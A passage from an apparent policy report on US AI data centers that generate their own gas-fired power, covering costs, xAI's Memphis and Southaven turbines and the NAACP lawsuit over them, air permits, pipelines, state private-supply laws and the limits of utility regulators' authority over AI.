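Early experience with on-site plants has been mixed. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia on eight turbines since September 2025 because the local utility could not connect it for years. In summer 2026 the plant failed, and the site ran on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours, according to Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*. That is four times the grid's average outage time for a whole year. Latitude Media also describes developers with no maintenance staff calling large power companies for help with broken turbines.

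Solar panels and batteries need no gas, but the one operating example is tiny. In Nevada, the developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a data center on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It had power 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate, it would lack power for about 70 hours a year, which might be acceptable for training a model but not for a service with paying users.

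### Islands, bridges and permanent mixtures

An *islanded* data center generates all its own power and has no working connection to the grid. A *bridge* plant powers a campus until the utility connects it, and then usually becomes the backup. Other campuses use both grid and on-site power permanently, as the 500 MW campus could at the substation with only 300 MW to spare.

On-site plants that developers describe as islanded, or separate from the grid, may turn out to be temporary substitutes for a grid connection. Amazon plans a 7.65 GW gas plant for a campus in Pecos County, Texas, with no grid connection at first. Amazon told Thomas (2026, *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*) that the campus was "designed to transition to grid-connected service as interconnection timelines allow". On Energy expects even fully islanded campuses to move toward the grid as they mature.

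Minimum charges also discourage developers from running on-site plants once the grid connection arrives. Dominion's GS-5 tariff bills large customers for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and 60% of the generation, whether or not they use it. Generating a megawatt-hour on site therefore saves a campus little more than the grid's energy charge, which is often less than the cost of running its own plant. The plant that powered the campus before it was connected then sits idle most of the time. If the connection comes late, the campus may burn gas for years longer than its owner intended.

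### The gas plant at Abilene

Crusoe built a gas plant at the Abilene campus it is developing for Oracle and OpenAI. The 300 MW plant supplements limited utility service while Crusoe waits for more, its data center chief, Chris Dolan, told Saxena (2026) in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*. Crusoe uses the plant and the grid together to supply the campus's first 1.2 GW.

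The plant has ten turbines, five aeroderivative and five industrial, with a combined rating of 360 MW, so it could lose any one of them and still deliver 300 MW. Crusoe also applied to build the 16-inch pipeline that feeds it. Pandey and colleagues explain that the campus did not need a more elaborate plant because it would mainly train models, and training runs already stop often when chips fail. Crusoe saved money by leaving out the usual diesel generators, since the turbines can serve as backup once the full grid connection arrives.

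The Information reported that the site had technical problems with its backup turbines and cooling equipment, according to Latitude Media.

Even at full output, the plant can supply only a quarter of the campus's 1.2 GW, so Crusoe still depends on the Texas grid for the rest. Tom's Hardware reports that Crusoe has acquired 29 more turbines of the aeroderivative model used at Abilene, with a combined output of up to 986 MW. If installed there, they could supply the remaining 900 MW, with little spare capacity for breakdowns.

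### How xAI powered the Colossus sites

Elon Musk's company xAI showed in 2024 that a large AI data center could start without waiting for a grid connection. It built its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, and by 2025 the site drew about 300 MW. To avoid the wait for new turbines, xAI rented 16 MW turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure that were small enough for ordinary trucks to carry. It also used 34 truck-mounted gas engines from VoltaGrid.

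The turbines could not adjust smoothly to the chips' demand for power, which jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. These jumps caused twisting vibrations that wear out the shaft between a turbine and its generator. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries, which steady the load on the turbines by charging when the chips' demand falls and discharging when it rises. Turbines at the campus have cracked, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Latitude Media. Once the utility connected the site, the generators could serve as backup.

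For Colossus 2, xAI separated the power plant from the data center. It bought a warehouse in Memphis in March 2025 and the site of a former Duke Energy power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it could run turbines under different permitting rules. Power lines connect the two. Using satellite images, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) established in *xAI's Colossus 2* that the warehouse had enough cooling for about 200 MW of computing by late August. They estimate that xAI took six months to reach this stage and the companies behind Abilene took 15.

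The Southaven plant began with seven turbines of 35 MW each. To add more, xAI formed a joint venture for about 900 MW with Solaris, which owns 50.1% of the venture. By May 2026, the Memphis and Southaven sites had nearly 60 turbines totaling 1,498 MW, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. xAI, which was building at Southaven under the name SpaceXAI by August, has also installed eight converted jet engines that can produce up to 400 MW in total.

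Musk's companies are securing their own supply of generating equipment. In July 2026, SpaceX acquired APR Energy, which owns more than 1 GW of trailer-mounted generators. Musk's group is also starting to make turbine blades, which can take 60 to 90 weeks to manufacture. The Colossus sites avoided the wait for a utility, but their expansion depends on equipment that other developers are also competing for.

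### What an earlier start is worth

On-site power nearly always costs more than grid power, so the case for it rests on time. On Energy's estimate starts from a premium of $15 to $35 for each megawatt-hour over grid power at $69. One megawatt of demand running all year uses 8,760 MWh, so the premium comes to between $131,000 and $307,000 a year. On Energy puts its present value over 20 years at $1.58 million per MW. (Present value counts a payment due in the future as less than the same payment today.)

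On Energy values starting 2.5 years earlier at $3.1 million per MW, or $1.24 million per MW for each year gained. Starting about 15 months earlier would therefore cover the premium of $1.58 million per MW. The 500 MW campus would pay an extra $790 million for its power and gain $1.55 billion from starting 2.5 years earlier.

The present value of the premium depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage used to reduce the value of future payments. On Energy does not give its rate, but a present value of $1.58 million implies about 12.5% at $25, the middle of the range. At 8%, the same $25 premium is worth $2.15 million and takes 21 months to recover. At 8% and $35, it is worth $3 million, which would cancel nearly all the gain from starting 2.5 years earlier.

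The head start may also be shorter than 2.5 years. Engines take 18 to 24 months to deliver power, while grid upgrades in Texas take a median of 32.7 months after the studies are finished. A developer that has finished its studies would therefore gain only 9 to 15 months by ordering engines, which on these figures would not quite cover their cost. With a year of studies still to go, the gain would be 21 to 27 months, which would more than cover it.

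Published estimates of AI revenue give a very different answer. Pandey and colleagues estimated that a company renting out computing power earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, it would recover the $1.58 million premium in 48 to 58 days. Nine months later, Holbrook and colleagues estimated that a company selling access to its own leading models could take in $100 million a year per megawatt, which would cover the premium in six days.

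Revenue is the right measure only for a company that already has idle chips. A company that has not yet bought chips also postpones their cost when it waits. At Nvidia's prices, a campus costs about $7.75 million a year per megawatt, and grid electricity adds $0.6 million. Subtracting both from the $10 million to $12 million in revenue leaves $1.65 million to $3.65 million, before staff and financing. The premium then takes about five to twelve months to recover, much closer to On Energy's 15 months.

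Whether on-site generation is worthwhile depends far more on the value of computing than on the price of power. Estimates of the value of a year of operation range from $1.24 million to $100 million per megawatt, a factor of 80, while the highest power premium is little more than twice the lowest. If AI revenue stays near today's levels, a leading AI company should build its own plant even if that saves only a few months. If revenue collapses, the owner of an islanded campus may be left paying for a plant that cost about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing.

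### Planned, under construction and running

At the end of November 2026, gas plants serving US data centers directly had 4.9 GW in operation and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Cleanview figures in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Developers had announced more than 115 GW, so about 4% of the announced capacity was running. Cleanview, a market research firm, had launched a daily tracker in October with over 100 plants. Other counts differ widely:

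| Count | Date | Planned or in development | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, worldwide | March 2026 | 114 GW | About 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Cleanview, US | June 2026 | About 90 GW | About 1 GW | About 2 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, US | August 2026 | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | Not given |
| Cleanview, US | October–November 2026 | Over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |

BloombergNEF's figures come from Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), and Cleanview's June figures come from Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*. Cleanview's June figure for capacity under construction was probably too low, since BloombergNEF had found several times as much three months earlier. The figures for capacity in operation agree more closely. SemiAnalysis expects about 3 GW of computing equipment to use on-site power by the end of 2026. If other sites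 have the same ratio of generation to computing as Shackelford County, that equipment would need 4.9 GW of generating capacity, which equals Cleanview's total.

Until recently, one company was responsible for most on-site power at this scale. In June, its Colossus sites accounted for about three quarters of the capacity in operation.

The announcements are much less reliable. Martos found that more than half of the projects planned for data centers had no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter had no start year. In Texas, the developer of the Hubbard campus applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generation, but its gas contract would fuel only about 750 MW. Fermi America advertises a huge private power grid as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable building work for months because the company had no tenant. Sheldon Kimber, who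 heads Google's power developer Intersect, told Latitude Media that the project pipeline is crowded "largely with trash".

Binding orders are better evidence, and Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of them for on-site generation at AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. These orders support SemiAnalysis's forecast that well over half of new US data centers will be powered on site from 2028. S&P Global expects much less, forecasting that on-site plants will serve 22 to 32 GW of demand through 2030, or 26% of new North American capacity.

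Much of the gap comes from different forecasts of total data center growth. S&P Global's share implies roughly 85 to 120 GW of new data centers through 2030, whereas SemiAnalysis expects annual additions to reach 84 GW by then. S&P Global's forecast already looks low. The plants now running or under construction total 20.7 GW and, after allowing for spares, could serve about 18 GW. That is most of S&P Global's lower figure, with four years left. Thomas's lowest estimate for the end of 2027 was 5 GW in operation, and the total has nearly reached that a year early.

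### The case for connecting to the grid

RMI, a US clean energy research group, argues that developers should connect to the grid instead of building their own gas plants. In *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers*, Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary (2026) write that a grid connection is cleaner and more affordable, and can be fast enough if utilities and regulators make it as quick as building on-site gas.

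SemiAnalysis and On Energy also accept that on-site power is more expensive than grid power. The owner of a private plant has to buy all its own spares, while the grid's customers share theirs. Private plants can also raise costs for everyone else. Matthias Fripp of the research group Energy Innovation told MIT Technology Review that more demand for gas could raise prices for the roughly 60% of US households that heat or cook with it.

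BloombergNEF's estimate supports RMI on emissions. If developers build every planned on-site gas plant in the United States, the plants could emit 345 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035, 152 million (almost 80%) more than if the same data centers used grid power. The gap depends on which power plants would have served the data centers, because a grid that is short of power may burn more gas and coal to meet new demand. But few of the planned on-site plants use combined-cycle turbines, so they would probably emit more than the grid would even if it met all the new demand with modern gas plants.

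Speed is the weakest part of the argument for generating power on site. Astrid Atkinson, who heads the software company Camus, and Jesse Jenkins of Princeton University told Roberts (2026), in *For data centers, a little flexibility goes a long way*, that interruptible service would let utilities connect data centers much sooner. Camus sells software for flexible connections, so it would benefit from the change. Roberts estimated that a data center would spend 10% to 20% of the time on its own power, or 876 to 1,752 hours a year. That is at least five times the 175 hours that Walsh and colleagues suggested, and too much for ordinary diesel backup. A developer that accepted such terms might still have to buy engines, although it would burn much less gas in them.

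Utilities may not want to connect data centers faster. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) proposes that governments give data centers quicker grid access in exchange for terms that benefit all customers. Pomerantz expects investor-owned utilities to oppose the idea at least as strongly as developers do, because it threatens the utilities' profits.

How long a company should wait for the grid instead of generating its own power depends on how much an earlier start is worth to it. At On Energy's value for an earlier start, a developer should prefer the grid if the connection comes less than about 15 months after its own plant could start. A cloud company that already has chips in the building and would earn $10 million a year per megawatt should wait no more than about two months. The proposals now before FERC could bring some connections within the 15-month limit, but they are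 unlikely to meet the two-month limit where the grid needs a new line.

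## Permissions that on-site power still needs

A developer that builds its own gas plant no longer has to wait for a utility's connection study, but it still needs a permit for the plant's exhaust, a pipeline to bring the fuel, and a legal right to use or sell the electricity. State environmental agencies, pipeline regulators and legislatures grant these permissions, and neighbors can sue in federal court to enforce the air rules.

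### How a gas plant gets an air permit

Turbines and engines that burn gas emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form smog and fine particles. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much of each common pollutant the outside air may contain. Each state writes a plan for staying within the limits, and state or local agencies issue permits under that plan.

Where the air meets federal limits, a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year generally counts as a major source, and its owner must get a permit before construction starts. The owner must show by computer modeling that the plant will not push the local air over a limit, and the public can comment on the draft permit. The permitting agency also sets an emission limit based on the *best available control technology*, the deepest reduction it considers achievable after weighing cost and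 energy use. Where the air already fails a federal limit, the owner must match the lowest achievable emission rate and pay for cuts elsewhere to offset the plant's pollution.

Most trailer-mounted turbines come with a guarantee of 25 parts per million (ppm) of NOx in the exhaust. If the 500 MW campus ran on such turbines all year, using 9.5 million British thermal units of gas per megawatt-hour, it would emit about 1,900 tons of NOx. At 5 ppm it would emit about 380 tons, and it would have to reach roughly 3 ppm to get below the 250-ton threshold. That normally takes *selective catalytic reduction*, in which the exhaust mixes with ammonia and passes over a catalyst that turns NOx into nitrogen and water. Agencies also count spare units as if they ran all year, unless the owner accepts a binding limit on their use.

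EPA separately sets minimum standards for new turbines everywhere. Its January 2026 revision, summarized in *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), requires 5 ppm only for large turbines that run more than 45% of the time. The smaller turbines that AI developers have mostly bought need to reach only 15 or 25 ppm. EPA's 2024 proposal had relied on catalytic controls much more widely, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*. A strict limit on a data center's private plant will therefore usually come from the state's permit, and won't apply if the plant avoids that permit.

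The Clean Air Act gives an agency one year to decide on a complete permit application for a major source, not counting the modeling beforehand or any appeal afterward. A developer can shorten the process by keeping its emissions under 250 tons and applying for a simpler permit, and Texas has a standard permit for generators that meet preset limits. Even the full process is short compared with the median of 32.7 months that Texas takes to build grid upgrades, but a company trying to open a data center in six months may not want to wait for it.

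### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's xAI avoided the wait twice by using turbines on trailers. The county health department treated those at the first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The company ran as many as 35 turbines there, then removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

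The county issued that permit in July 2025, the same month xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought the power plant site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On July 25, xAI vice president Brent Mayo wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the company's plans. The department replied on July 29 that it understood the turbines would be mobile and temporary, because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and that the company needed no air permit. The first three turbines were on site by August 1. By December 18 there were 27, able to generate at least 495 MW, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026).

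The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on April 14, 2026, under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue over violations when regulators do not act. The NAACP points out that temporary use is not among the 15 permitting exemptions in Mississippi's plan. Mobile sources are exempt, but the NAACP argues that the term covers machines such as cars and trains, which pollute while they move. The Southaven turbines sit on concrete pads, connected to gas lines and at least ten transformers. Each turbine is about 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026).

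The plaintiffs estimate that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx, 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, each year. That much NOx is nearly six times the yearly reduction that EPA expects from its new turbine rule by 2032. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. As the company expanded to 69 turbines by summer 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers raised their estimate to more than 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

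These are estimates of what the turbines could emit, and no court has ruled on them. Their scale is plausible, since the 500 MW campus would emit about 1,900 tons at 25 ppm. Actual emissions may be lower because the 14 smallest of the original 27 turbines have catalytic controls or were due to get them.

The company says its monitoring shows that local air meets EPA standards. The NAACP says several years of monitoring in Memphis and the Mississippi county show too much ozone, which forms from NOx. The county is still officially classified as meeting the federal limits, so a new plant there can qualify for the less strict of the two kinds of major permit.

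### EPA's rule and the Justice Department's attempt to end the case

EPA's January 2026 rule undercut the company's legal position. The agency wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that a turbine mounted on a trailer can "still be considered stationary". EPA created a category for temporary turbines, which may stay at one site for up to 24 months if they meet a 25 ppm limit. The owner may not restart the 24-month period by replacing one temporary turbine with another or by moving a turbine within the site. EPA declined to exempt temporary turbines altogether. It did exempt portable turbines certified under the separate standards for mobile engines, but said it knew of none in temporary use.

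The rule sets emission standards and does not directly decide which plants need a construction permit, so it did not settle the dispute with the NAACP. But it made the federal government's position awkward when, on June 15, 2026, the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and dismiss it, arguing that EPA had rejected the NAACP's theory. The department said the lawsuit threatened national security by "seeking to shut off the power supply for artificial-intelligence innovation" that supports military operations, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). A Pentagon declaration described the military's reliance on xAI's model.

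MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026) reports that the company filed its own motion to dismiss, arguing that the turbines were mobile sources and that a sudden loss of power would largely stop its chatbot Grok. A court order against the generators would leave xAI with only its grid supply, which is a stronger threat than any utility can make against a campus that can run on its own power.

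Judge Debra Brown rejected both attempts to end the case. On October 19, she let the government join but found that the Clean Air Act gives it no right to dismiss a citizen's lawsuit on its own. She wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On October 30, she ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

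The October 30 ruling removes the company's main defense unless a higher court restores it. Brown has not yet ruled on whether the company broke the law or on the NAACP's request, made in May, to stop the turbines while the case continues. On November 30, the government asked her for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss the case (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

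### Why the lawsuit has not stopped the turbines

The company may remove the turbines before the litigation over them ends. In July 2026, it agreed with Mississippi's regulator to remove all 69 between August 2026 and July 2027. The Memphis Flyer (2026) reported that a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines will replace them, under a Clean Air Act permit that the state granted in March 2026. The NAACP and two other groups appealed that permit in April, according to the NAACP (2026). The July 2027 deadline falls just within EPA's 24-month period, counted from the arrival of the first turbines on August 1, 2025.

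The Southern Environmental Law Center, which with Earthjustice represents the NAACP, called the agreement "a stark reversal" of the company's promise to run the turbines for only a year. It said the company and the regulator had negotiated in secret, according to the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*. The regulator later let some of the turbines run without a permit for another five months because factory delays had held up the permanent ones.

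Fines are unlikely to deter a company of this size. A court can impose up to $124,426 for each day of violation, or about $61 million for a single continuing violation from August 1, 2025, to December 5, 2026, though it could count several violations. The maximum fine for one violation is less than the cost of running a 1 GW campus for three days, at about $21 million a day. Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* (2026) judged that the removal agreement was unlikely to slow the company's AI construction.

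The case matters more to developers that borrow to build their plants. If a judge can stop a plant that the state approved, a lender has good reason to insist on a full permit before construction. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to treat a state agency's approval as important but not conclusive. A developer that follows this advice will have to plan for the permit process that xAI skipped.

A plant with an air permit can still face other claims. Southaven residents have also sued over the noise, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026).

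### Gas pipelines and the wait for turbines

The 500 MW campus would burn about 110 million cubic feet of gas a day if it ran on simple turbines, roughly as much as 600,000 average American homes that use gas. An existing pipeline can supply that only if other customers have not already reserved the capacity. As with electricity, customers can buy firm or interruptible service, and those with interruptible service risk losing their gas on the coldest days, when households need it most. An islanded campus without firm gas would need stored fuel to keep running when its supply was cut off.

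If the campus needs a new pipeline, the type of approval required depends on whether the line carries gas in interstate commerce. FERC approves interstate lines, so a developer that avoids FERC's transmission rules may still depend on the agency for its gas supply. Under the Natural Gas Act, FERC decides whether the line serves "public convenience and necessity", a broader test than it applies to electricity rates. An approval lets the pipeline company take land by eminent domain. A major line often needs a year or two of review before construction, but companies can build many short connections under a general authorization.

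FERC usually accepts signed contracts for the gas as strong evidence that the public needs a pipeline, and an AI company can easily supply such a contract. FERC probably would not examine what the data center does with the electricity. In 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Seven County* that federal agencies do not have to study the environmental effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of the one they are approving.

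A state can still stop an interstate gas pipeline that crosses its rivers and wetlands, because the Clean Water Act requires the state's certification. FERC approved the Constitution Pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York in 2014, but New York refused certification in 2016 and the developers abandoned the project in 2020.

Gas pipelines that stay within one state generally need only that state's approval. In Texas, the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, issues a permit to operate a pipeline but does not decide whether the pipeline is needed or choose its route. This and the state's large gas supply help explain why so many on-site plants are in Texas. A permit for the plant does not guarantee fuel. At the Hubbard campus, the gas contract would run only about a seventh of the generators in the air permit application.

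The equipment shortage can delay a project longer than any of these regulators can. The wait for some large gas turbines is more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report cited by The Vanguard USA. Turbine manufacturers have no duty to serve, so they can favor the customer that pays the largest deposit or refuse one they dislike, which a utility generally cannot do. So far they have used that freedom to earn more from the shortage. A government that wanted to influence who gets turbines would need export controls or purchasing priorities, because no commission regulates these sales.

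### Selling electricity to a neighbor

A company can usually generate electricity for its own use without becoming a utility. Legal problems arise when one company owns the plant and another uses the power. Most states define a public utility as a company that supplies electricity to the public for payment, and courts have disagreed about how many customers make a "public".

In Florida, selling power to one customer is enough to make a company a public utility. The state's Supreme Court agreed with regulators on this in 1988, when PW Ventures wanted to build a plant to supply an industrial complex owned by the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. North Carolina's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2018, when a nonprofit sold a church the output of solar panels on the church's roof. In 2014, by contrast, Iowa's Supreme Court let a solar company sell power to the city of Dubuque.

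A company that becomes a public utility must have its rates approved and may have to serve others. Its sales may also be illegal from the start, because the state has already given the local utility the exclusive right to serve the area. Most of the cases involved small installations, but the same rules could apply to a 500 MW plant. AI campuses are exposed to these rules because they often involve several companies, such as Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI at Abilene.

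The simplest solution is for one company to own both the plant and the data center. At Southaven, a wholly owned subsidiary of xAI owns the site. A plant owner can also lease its equipment to the data center company, which generates its own power. Under a *tolling agreement*, the data center company buys the gas and pays the plant owner to turn it into electricity. Courts can look past a contract's wording, so a fixed monthly rent is safer than a price per megawatt-hour, which looks like a sale. A campus owner may also be able to include electricity in its tenants' rent. Texas law exempts a company that supplies only itself, its employees or its tenants.

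A data center company that leases the turbines still pays rent when they break down, unless the contract says otherwise. A plant owner that instead sells power to the data center can lose its status as an *exempt wholesale generator*, which is available only to companies that sell exclusively to buyers who resell the power. Without that status, the owner's parent company may face federal holding company rules.

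### States that allow private supply

Several legislatures changed the law in 2025 so that developers would not need these workarounds. New Hampshire's House Bill 672 lets a company sell electricity without becoming a public utility if its system has no connection to the grid. The law removes nearly all utility regulation for these systems, but New England's gas pipelines are so full in winter that a large gas-fired campus there may be unable to get fuel.

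Utah's Senate Bill 132 covers new customers that expect to need at least 100 MW within five years. They must first ask the local utility for service. If the two sides cannot agree on terms, the customer can buy from a private generator, including through a closed system that is not connected to the utility's lines. The utility can therefore no longer block a project by offering poor terms.

West Virginia's House Bill 2014 lets private plants supply data centers inside state-certified microgrid districts without the Public Service Commission setting their rates. It also prevents counties and towns from applying their zoning and noise rules to these projects. The state air permit is therefore one of the few decisions that residents can contest. In 2025, residents of Tucker County appealed the permit for a gas plant proposed to power a data center, after the developer blacked out much of its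 application. They argued that the state should have treated the plant as a major source of air pollution.

Ohio's House Bill 15 lets a private plant serve one large business customer or a group of them. The plant must be on property that the customers or the plant's owner control, and the power must reach them without using the utility's lines. The customers can keep their utility connection, unlike New Hampshire's off-grid providers.

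Texas already allowed self-supply, and most of the state has retail competition. Senate Bill 6 now requires the state commission to review any new arrangement in which an existing grid-connected plant would supply a large customer behind the meter. The commission can impose conditions or reject the arrangement. The law therefore favors developers that build new plants over those that divert power from the grid.

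These laws remove the local utility's control over a private sale, but a legislature can narrow them if pollution or gas prices become a political problem. A campus with a 20-year plant depends on lawmakers leaving the exemption in place for most of that time.

### Returning to the grid

Many companies that begin with off-grid power still want a grid connection later, as Amazon does for its campus in Pecos County, Texas. A connection could give the owner cheaper power and a backup that does not depend on the same gas pipeline as its on-site plant. It would also let the owner sell surplus power, although FERC regulates wholesale sales in most of the country. In New Hampshire, a provider that connected would lose its exemption, so a developer would have to choose between light regulation and grid backup.

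The utility has to keep lines and generation ready for a customer that may need them only when its own plant fails. It recovers the cost through a *standby charge*, a monthly payment for reserved capacity, and bills separately for any energy the customer uses. *Data Center Private Power* (Farney, 2026) describes utilities and regulators working out who pays for the public system that backs up private plants.

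The federal Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 gives some generators a right to backup service at non-discriminatory rates. It covers plants that also use their waste heat, and renewable plants of up to 80 MW. Gas engines that only make electricity do not qualify, so their owner depends on the state's tariff for backup service.

Dominion's large-customer rate in Virginia requires customers to pay for at least 60% of the generation capacity and 85% of the wires capacity they reserve. A campus that reserved 500 MW for full backup and never used it would owe between $73 million and $104 million a year. That is $146,000 to $207,000 per megawatt, on top of the $131,000 to $307,000 premium that On Energy estimates for on-site generation. The combined cost is well under a tenth of what the campus costs to run, so a leading AI company could pay it. A smaller developer might reserve only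 100 MW, enough for cooling and its most urgent work, and shut down everything else if its plant failed.

A campus that requests backup power from the utility also joins the queue it tried to avoid. The utility has to study whether its lines can carry 500 MW when the private plant fails, even if that happens once a year. Interruptible backup can avoid some upgrades, but the utility may have no power to spare during a winter storm that also cuts off the plant's gas.

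A data center campus that generates its own power off the grid doesn't have to wait for the utility, but state air agencies can still deny it a permit. An agency must deny a major permit if modeling shows that the plant would break an air quality limit. In areas with clean air, federal rules also cap how much pollution may rise above a baseline, and plants generally use up that allowance in the order they apply. A second or third gas-powered campus in the same county may therefore need more expensive pollution controls or have to build elsewhere.

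## What utilities, regulators and campaigners want from the decision

Utilities and regulators can delay a data center without having any opinion about AI. To slow or shape AI development deliberately, they would need both the desire and the legal authority. Utilities mostly want to connect data centers, because they profit from the construction. Regulators must decide mainly on cost, reliability and fair access. Most campaigners want lower bills, cleaner air and water, or a local veto.

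### Who gains when a data center connects

Bill Fehrman, chief executive of AEP Ohio's parent company, AEP, told investors in spring 2026 that AEP would need 63 GW by 2030, nearly double its current 32 GW, and that data centers would account for 90% of the increase, according to WYSU's *AEP expects to double total power needed by 2030* (2026). The increase may be larger, because the 63 GW could all be new demand. Fehrman said 53 GW of it was in Texas and Ohio and the other 10 GW needed new generation. Those figures fit better with new demand than with a total, since AEP already serves customers in nine other states.

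Fehrman also described a five-year capital plan of $78 billion. If commissions let AEP recover all of it at a 7% return, AEP's shareholders and lenders would receive about $5.5 billion a year before depreciation reduced the balance. AEP would give up much of that return if it refused data centers. But commissions have to approve the spending, so AEP can't ignore public anger over bills. Worland (2025) describes this tension in *AI Is Great for Utilities. It's Also a Political Headache*. Fehrman told the same investors that AEP would try to keep increases in household bills "manageable".

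Companies such as Constellation and Talen sell power at market prices and don't earn a regulated return on new lines. They want long contracts with data centers, and they also profit when power is scarce. A company that sold 1,000 MW in PJM's capacity auctions earned about $10.6 million for 2024/25 and will earn about $122 million for 2027/28. They therefore have little reason to keep data centers out and some reason to hope that competitors build new plants slowly.

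Households and manufacturers want protection from the costs. About 23% of American voters consider essential utility services unaffordable, according to Lawfare, and consumer groups in several states report a surge in complaints and filings at utility commissions. Ohio's manufacturers, however, are also fighting in court to stop AEP Ohio from singling out one industry. Households and manufacturers might both benefit from fewer data centers where power is scarce, but a tariff that made data centers pay their full cost would serve them just as well. An AI company could therefore satisfy both groups without changing its models.

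### What a commission may lawfully consider

When a regulated utility wants to build a power plant, the state commission decides whether the plant is in the "public convenience and necessity". The commission also reviews the utility's long-term supply plan and sets the retail rates that pay for it, as Tech Policy Press' *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* explains. Commissioners can ask whether the demand is real, whether a cheaper option exists, whether the grid will stay reliable and whether each class of customers pays its share. They can also ask whether a customer is likely to meet its obligations throughout the contract. They must base their decisions on evidence in the record, or a court can overturn them.

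In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a federal regulator's duty to serve the public interest was not "a broad license to promote the general public welfare". The NAACP had asked FERC's predecessor to prohibit job discrimination at the utilities it regulated. The Court said the agency could consider discrimination only where it affected matters such as rates, for example if a utility tried to bill its customers for the cost of losing a discrimination lawsuit. By the same reasoning, FERC could probably consider how an AI company trains its models if the training caused power swings that disturbed the grid, but not because the models might be dangerous.

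State commissions can have broader powers. Gocke (2024), in the *Yale Law Journal*, writes that they historically had complete authority over their electricity systems and will largely determine how the country responds to climate change. In 2021, Massachusetts required its utility regulator to weigh greenhouse gas emissions alongside reliability and affordability. A legislature could similarly require its regulator to consider AI safety, but the laws that Texas, Utah, West Virginia and Ohio passed in 2025 deal with power supply, reliability and cost.

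A commissioner worried about AI could still raise the subject as a financial risk. If Congress might halt the development of advanced AI, a campus built for it could close early and leave other customers with the bill. The commission could cite that risk to require more collateral than AEP Ohio does, which is half of minimum charges. This would protect customers if such a law passed, but it would not make one more likely.

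Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, calls public utility commissions "important, if indirect, regulators of AI" because they regulate data centers (Pluribus News, *Public utility commissions under microscope as proxy AI regulators*). Jason Shaw, chairman of Georgia's commission, described the job differently to the Atlanta chamber of commerce. He said his commission supports economic development by ensuring reliable power for new industries, while making data centers pay for the infrastructure they need (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2025).

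### Federal pressure for speed

The Trump administration wants data centers connected quickly, and Energy Secretary Wright's directive to FERC pursued that aim. Through the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, it has also sought to have technology companies pay for the power. President Trump has said that communities that reject data centers will become "backwards and poor", according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

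In March 2026, the White House also asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome, according to WSOC-TV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. If Congress agreed, federal law might override a state's instruction to its utility commission to weigh AI safety.

FERC's commissioners have mostly spoken of AI as a reason to connect data centers. *Governing the Energy Bottleneck* (2025), a draft law review article, quotes Commissioner Lindsay See calling data centers and AI "critical for our economy, and for matters of national security". See still voted to reject Talen and Amazon's expansion at Susquehanna in November 2024, because PJM had not justified its special contract terms. Likewise, alarm about AI would probably not lead FERC to reject a sound filing.

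### Rate cases and elections

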